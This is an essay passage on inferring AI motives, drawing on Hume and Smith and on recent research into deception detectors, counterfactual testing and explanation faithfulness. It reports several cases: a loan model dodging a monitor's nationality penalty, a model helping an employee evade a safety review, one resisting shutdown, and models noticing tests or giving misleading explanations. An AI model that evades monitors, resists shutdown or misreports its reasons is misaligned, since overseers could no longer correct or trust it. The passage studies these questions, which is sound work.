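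### Inferring a motive from behaviour

According to Hume, we can infer people's motives because circumstances, motives and actions are regularly connected. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also show plenty of regularity. Researchers can give a model the same request a hundred times and count its answers, whereas the nurse will see the caterer bid for this contract only once. If regularity were enough to infer motives, we could infer a machine's more easily than a person's.

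We can predict behaviour from its regularity alone, but the same behaviour can come from several motives, as with the prisoner's guards. When the agent is human, we narrow the possibilities by assuming that he wants and believes roughly what other people do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Lewis Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that we cannot safely make this assumption about a language model. A deception detector would reveal when an AI system is trying to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. To test one, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, so they need to know what the system was trying to do.

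Lewis Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help us work out the third. If a dog wants food and believes there is some on the table, we can guess what it will do. We can also work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we are fairly sure that it wants to eat, flee, fight or mate. With a language model, we are often unsure both what it believes and what it wants, if it wants anything. We then have to infer both from its behaviour, and many combinations of belief and desire will fit.

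In one example, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. The model had to summarise each application, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Similarly, an opossum that plays dead deceives its enemies, but it probably has no plan to change what they think.

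Role-play also makes a machine's motives harder to judge. In one scenario from the MASK test, a model plays a US Secret Service agent who knows of an incident at the store of classified documents he is guarding. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. An actor who plays Iago knows he is acting and deceives nobody in the audience, but it is not clear whether the model knew it was acting.

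A request can also change what a model believes. Lewis Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the original instruction changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere. Human beliefs are usually steadier, which helps us treat what somebody said yesterday as evidence of what they believe today.

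Sometimes a little more behaviour makes one motive much more likely. In another test, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that he would use the right answer to make a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong answer, which looks like a well-meant lie, but it then told him that it was trying to hinder his plan. A system that wanted to deceive him would probably have kept quiet. Hume thought that actions reveal more than words, but in a conversation a chatbot's words are almost its only actions. When a system also spends money or writes software, an observer can compare what it does with what it says, so the nurse may learn more from the fund's accounts than from talking to the system that runs it.

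Lewis Smith and colleagues also follow Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. They accept that several beliefs may yield the same predictions, and that there may then be no fact about which one the system has. Hume and Adam Smith, by contrast, would have said that the caterer's greed and the former patient's kindness were different motives even if they had always led to the same acts. On Dennett's view, if two motives explained equally well everything the fund's system would ever do, there might be no fact for the nurse to get wrong in choosing between them.

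### Changing the circumstances

The nurse could not find out what the caterer would have given without a contract, because nobody can rerun his decision with the contract removed. Researchers can run almost exactly this kind of test on a language model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the procedure. They gave models tens of thousands of requests, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. A second AI system, the investigator, looked for unexpected behaviour, then altered the request in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. One model, for example, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses because the labels "max" and "min" misled it. When the investigator replaced them with "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

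Suppose the fund's instructions include a sentence about its owners welcoming good publicity. If the system gives to the hospital in 27 of 30 trials with that sentence and in 4 of 30 without it, the sentence accounts for most of the donations, and this is better evidence than anyone will ever have about the caterer.

But it is evidence about a cause, which need not be a motive. The sentence may have given the system a desire for publicity, or only a belief about what its owners want. It may also have prompted the system to name a well-known institution, as the labels prompted the mistake in the code. Karvonen and colleagues found a model that helped an employee to evade a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". We know what made it help, but not whether it was trying to be bold or had wrongly concluded that honesty required it to help. When we learn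 that a contract changed what a caterer did, we can name his motive because we already know why caterers want contracts.

Further experiments can sometimes distinguish between possible motives. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which a model had resisted being switched off. It concluded that the model was trying to finish its task rather than preserve itself, because the resistance vanished when the instructions clearly put shutdown first. An observer would test the caterer in the same way, but researchers studying a machine can create the revealing situation instead of waiting for it.

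But a model may recognise that it is being tested. When Lewis Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had most likely written the instructions in MASK, it very often named AI researchers or engineers. A system that behaved well only when it suspected a test would be like the caterer who makes one more gift to win trust.

Hutcheson said that people cannot look into one another's hearts, but researchers can look inside a language model by recording the numbers it computes. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate these numbers into words or recognisable concepts. They asked an AI system to predict whether a change to a request would alter a model's behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually identified both the relevant feature of the request and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's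 output explicitly stated that connection for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered behaviour. Such tools have worked better on models that researchers had specially trained to hide something, because the hidden material stood out as unrelated to the conversation. Experiments are still a better guide to ordinary behaviour than these tools.

### Asking the machine for its reasons

The nurse could ask the system why it gave. An explanation is called faithful if it reports what produced the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates this with a model judging someone's motive. The model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and decides that Jordan was being generous. If the story says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model changes its verdict. A faithful explanation would mention the secrecy,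 and one that still praised Jordan's generosity would not explain why the verdict changed.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and E their accuracy with it, the gain is

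(E − A)/(1 − A).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations were informative but left most errors in place. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors.

The explanations were least useful in moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. This one extra question was enough to show that the stated principle had not produced the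 model's choices. Kant warned of a similar mistake in people, who credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain in each case.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
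| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference was consistent, but an outsider's explanation was still about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. Similarly, Nisbett and Bellows found that outsiders guessed almost the same reasons that people gave for their opinions of a job applicant.

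Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a request would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The results are compatible because the studies used different models and tasks. Together they suggest that any special self-knowledge is small and does not appear in every test.

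A model can describe itself correctly without having self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves "introspection" for reports that are true and that the model makes because they are true. A model might correctly call itself cautious only because it has learned that AI systems usually describe themselves that way. In the experiments, a model learned to make decisions before it could accurately describe how it made them, but its descriptions then improved without any training in self-description. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers further evidence that reports can depend on what they describe. After researchers trained models on explanations of the models' original behaviour, the models' explanations followed their behaviour as it changed.

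*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that models have no access to the processes behind their answers, that asking for an explanation may change the answer, and that a model may say whatever will please the user. The claim about access looks too strong given these experiments, but the other two points are good reasons for the nurse not to rely on the system's word. She would do better to ask for its reason, then change the circumstances and see whether its behaviour still fits that reason.

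### Imagining a machine's situation

The nurse can imagine the system's situation even without the likeness between minds that Hume and Adam Smith relied on. She can suppose that she has a fund to spend and has just read that the patients need better beds. She would feel concern for them and give. But she learns from this only what would move a nurse in that position, and she has no particular reason to think it moved the system.

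In AdamSmithWorks' *Artificial Sociality* (2025), the philosopher Douglas Den Uyl uses Smith to set a more demanding standard. He argues that spectator and sufferer actively adjust their feelings to each other, rather than just finding that they match. If two people merely discover that they feel the same, each has found a copy of himself and learned nothing about the other. Den Uyl compares this adjustment to bargaining, in which both sides keep adjusting until they reach terms that suit them both.

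To meet this standard, a robot would have to imagine our circumstances, enter into our feelings and adjust its own to them. We would also have to understand the robot well enough to adjust our feelings to its own, if it has any. Den Uyl does not say whether robots can do this, because he does not know enough about them. After briefly trying the companion chatbot Replika, he says that the robots he knows of seem to tell people what they want to hear. He suggests that if a chatbot expresses grief at your loss, the response is "you externalizing yourself". He does not object to this, since people also find comfort in pets.

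Den Uyl's caution is sensible, but his standard is for companionship, which requires more than approval does. Smith's spectator can approve of a man who has made no effort to imagine her point of view, provided that his feeling suits his situation. She can even sympathise with the dead, who cannot adjust to anyone. A machine that failed Den Uyl's test might therefore still have a motive that she could enter into, but she would lose a way of discovering her mistakes. When a friend's grief is milder than we imagined, we can tell from his manner, but a chatbot that reflects our own feelings will seem to confirm whatever we imagined.

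People readily imagine feelings. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes, people watched moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent language, as people see faces in clouds. Knowing that the speaker is a computer may not remove the impression. A better imitation would make the impression last through a long conversation, though some philosophers take its lasting as a reason to think language models are different from ELIZA.

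So the nurse's ability to imagine the system's concern easily is no evidence that it feels any. Nor does it prove that the system feels nothing, because people who see faces in clouds also see real ones. She needs independent evidence. Eyal and colleagues found that couples understood each other best by asking, but this works less well with machines. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change of wording can shift what models say about their own states even when those states, as far as they affect the task, stay the same. If the system says that it cares about the patients, the nurse should find out whether it would have said so had the question been worded differently.

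She might instead leave feelings aside and consider only the system's reasons. Smith compared approving of a feeling to approving of an opinion, and she can see that the need for beds is a good reason to give. This is a real kind of understanding, and it may be the most she can have. But Smith's propriety also depends on whether a person feels too strongly or too weakly, and that standard cannot apply to a system without feelings.

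On some accounts of emotion, the nurse would have more to judge. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, note that the Stoics identified an emotion with assent to a judgement of value, and that some researchers now argue that language models have "functional emotions", internal representations of emotions that influence what they do. On such an account, the nurse could ask whether the system responded too strongly or too weakly to the patients' needs. She would be comparing its response with her own, but would not be sharing an experience with it.

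### Gratitude and resentment without feeling

A patient who sleeps better in a new bed may want to thank whoever paid for it. The fund's system meets one of Smith's three conditions for a complete object of gratitude, because it has caused pleasure. It may also have acted from a design that the patient approves of, if the nurse's experiments support that conclusion. If it feels nothing, it fails the remaining condition, the ability to feel pleasure or pain. The patient's thanks then cannot please it, any more than they could please the plank that saved the sailor, although the plank had no design.

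*The heart of an AI* argues that AI cannot at present develop a moral sense, because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy. A machine might follow moral rules and even work out the right course of action, but it would not grasp morality as people do. The article compares such a machine to a researcher who has watched pigeons for years. She can predict their routes, but she could not choose a route by the earth's magnetic field, because she lacks the sense they use.

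The comparison shows only that she cannot navigate as a pigeon does, and she might navigate very well with a compass. *The heart of an AI* also describes AI as working from predefined rules, which does not fit current language models. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that the leading models can identify and weigh the morally relevant features of new cases, and are less easily swayed than most people by how someone describes a case.

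A sentimentalist can reply that a correct verdict is still not approval. A colour-blind man with an instrument can sort red cards from green ones, but he does not see red. If approval is a feeling, a machine without feelings can predict what we will approve of but cannot approve of it. This is a strong reply, but it concerns whether the machine can be a spectator, and the patient wants to know whether it can be a benefactor. Shaftesbury's good-natured horse has good affections even though it cannot judge them. A system could likewise lack a moral sense and still deserve approval if it had kind affections. If it has no affections, then by Hutcheson's standard it has no benevolence to approve of, even if its actions help people.

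Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that moral standing depends on feeling. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that people have a claim to equal justice because they have two capacities. One is a sense of justice, which includes understanding fair principles and acting from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good for oneself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with no conscious experience could have both capacities and would then be a person. They do not think any current system qualifies, or that one will unless somebody deliberately designs it to.

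The hardest part of their case is the requirement to act *from* principles and not merely in accordance with them, because this seems to refer to an inner motive. They reply that Rawls wanted to distinguish citizens who are committed to justice from those who will abandon it when it no longer suits them. These two groups differ in what they would do if circumstances changed. Researchers could test a system for this commitment by placing it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and checking whether it applied the same principles in both. They add, citing Kant, that people cannot prove the purity of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand such proof from a machine.

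One objection is that nothing can be good for a being that nothing moves. A system might pursue its listed goals efficiently, but success would mean nothing to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that some philosophers think a thing can be good for someone it does not move. Others hold that a good must suit a person's aims and values, and a system's goals could meet that condition without any feeling. They also say that we worry about people being unmoved mainly because we do not want anyone else to dictate what is good for them, and that it would be odd to use this worry to overrule a machine's own view of its good. This last answer assumes too much. We defer to people about their own good partly because they will have to live with the result, and it is disputed whether a machine has anything to live with.

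They are more persuasive when they argue that feeling alone cannot be what makes someone a person. They imagine a system that has both of Rawls's capacities but no feelings, and then an upgrade that gives it as much feeling as a shrimp. It would be strange if this upgrade turned it from something with the standing of a chair into a citizen. They also imagine such systems working alongside people and keeping to fair rules, but receiving no share of what they help produce. A defender of the feeling requirement can reply that feeling may be necessary without being sufficient, as a small spark is necessary to start an engine. But the defender still has to explain what feeling contributes to fair cooperation, which is difficult if the system already cooperates fairly without it.

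None of this quite answers the patient's question. Rawls's theory is about what citizens can claim from public institutions, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a liberal state should not inspect anyone's inner life before granting those claims. Smith likewise did not want courts to judge people's sentiments, but he thought gratitude depends on why our benefactor helped us. A reliable commitment to fair principles would earn the system trust, and perhaps rights. It would not show that the system gave because it cared about the patients, just as the reliability of Hume's gaoler did not show that he cared about his prisoner.

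Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer something closer to care. They argue that valuing other people is not the same as having warm feelings towards them, and that a system might be steadily disposed to consider people's welfare for their own sake. Such a system would partly give us what Smith says we like in a benefactor, which is to be valued as we value ourselves. A grateful patient could not give it pleasure, but he could repay it by helping with its aims, as people repay a dead benefactor by supporting a cause he believed in.

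Resentment is harder to satisfy in this way. Suppose the system diverts the money for the beds and a patient suffers. It could acknowledge the wrong, explain it correctly and never do it again. But Smith's resentful man wants the offender to suffer for what he did and to repent of it. If the system feels nothing, the patient can have it corrected or switched off, but he cannot make it suffer or repent.
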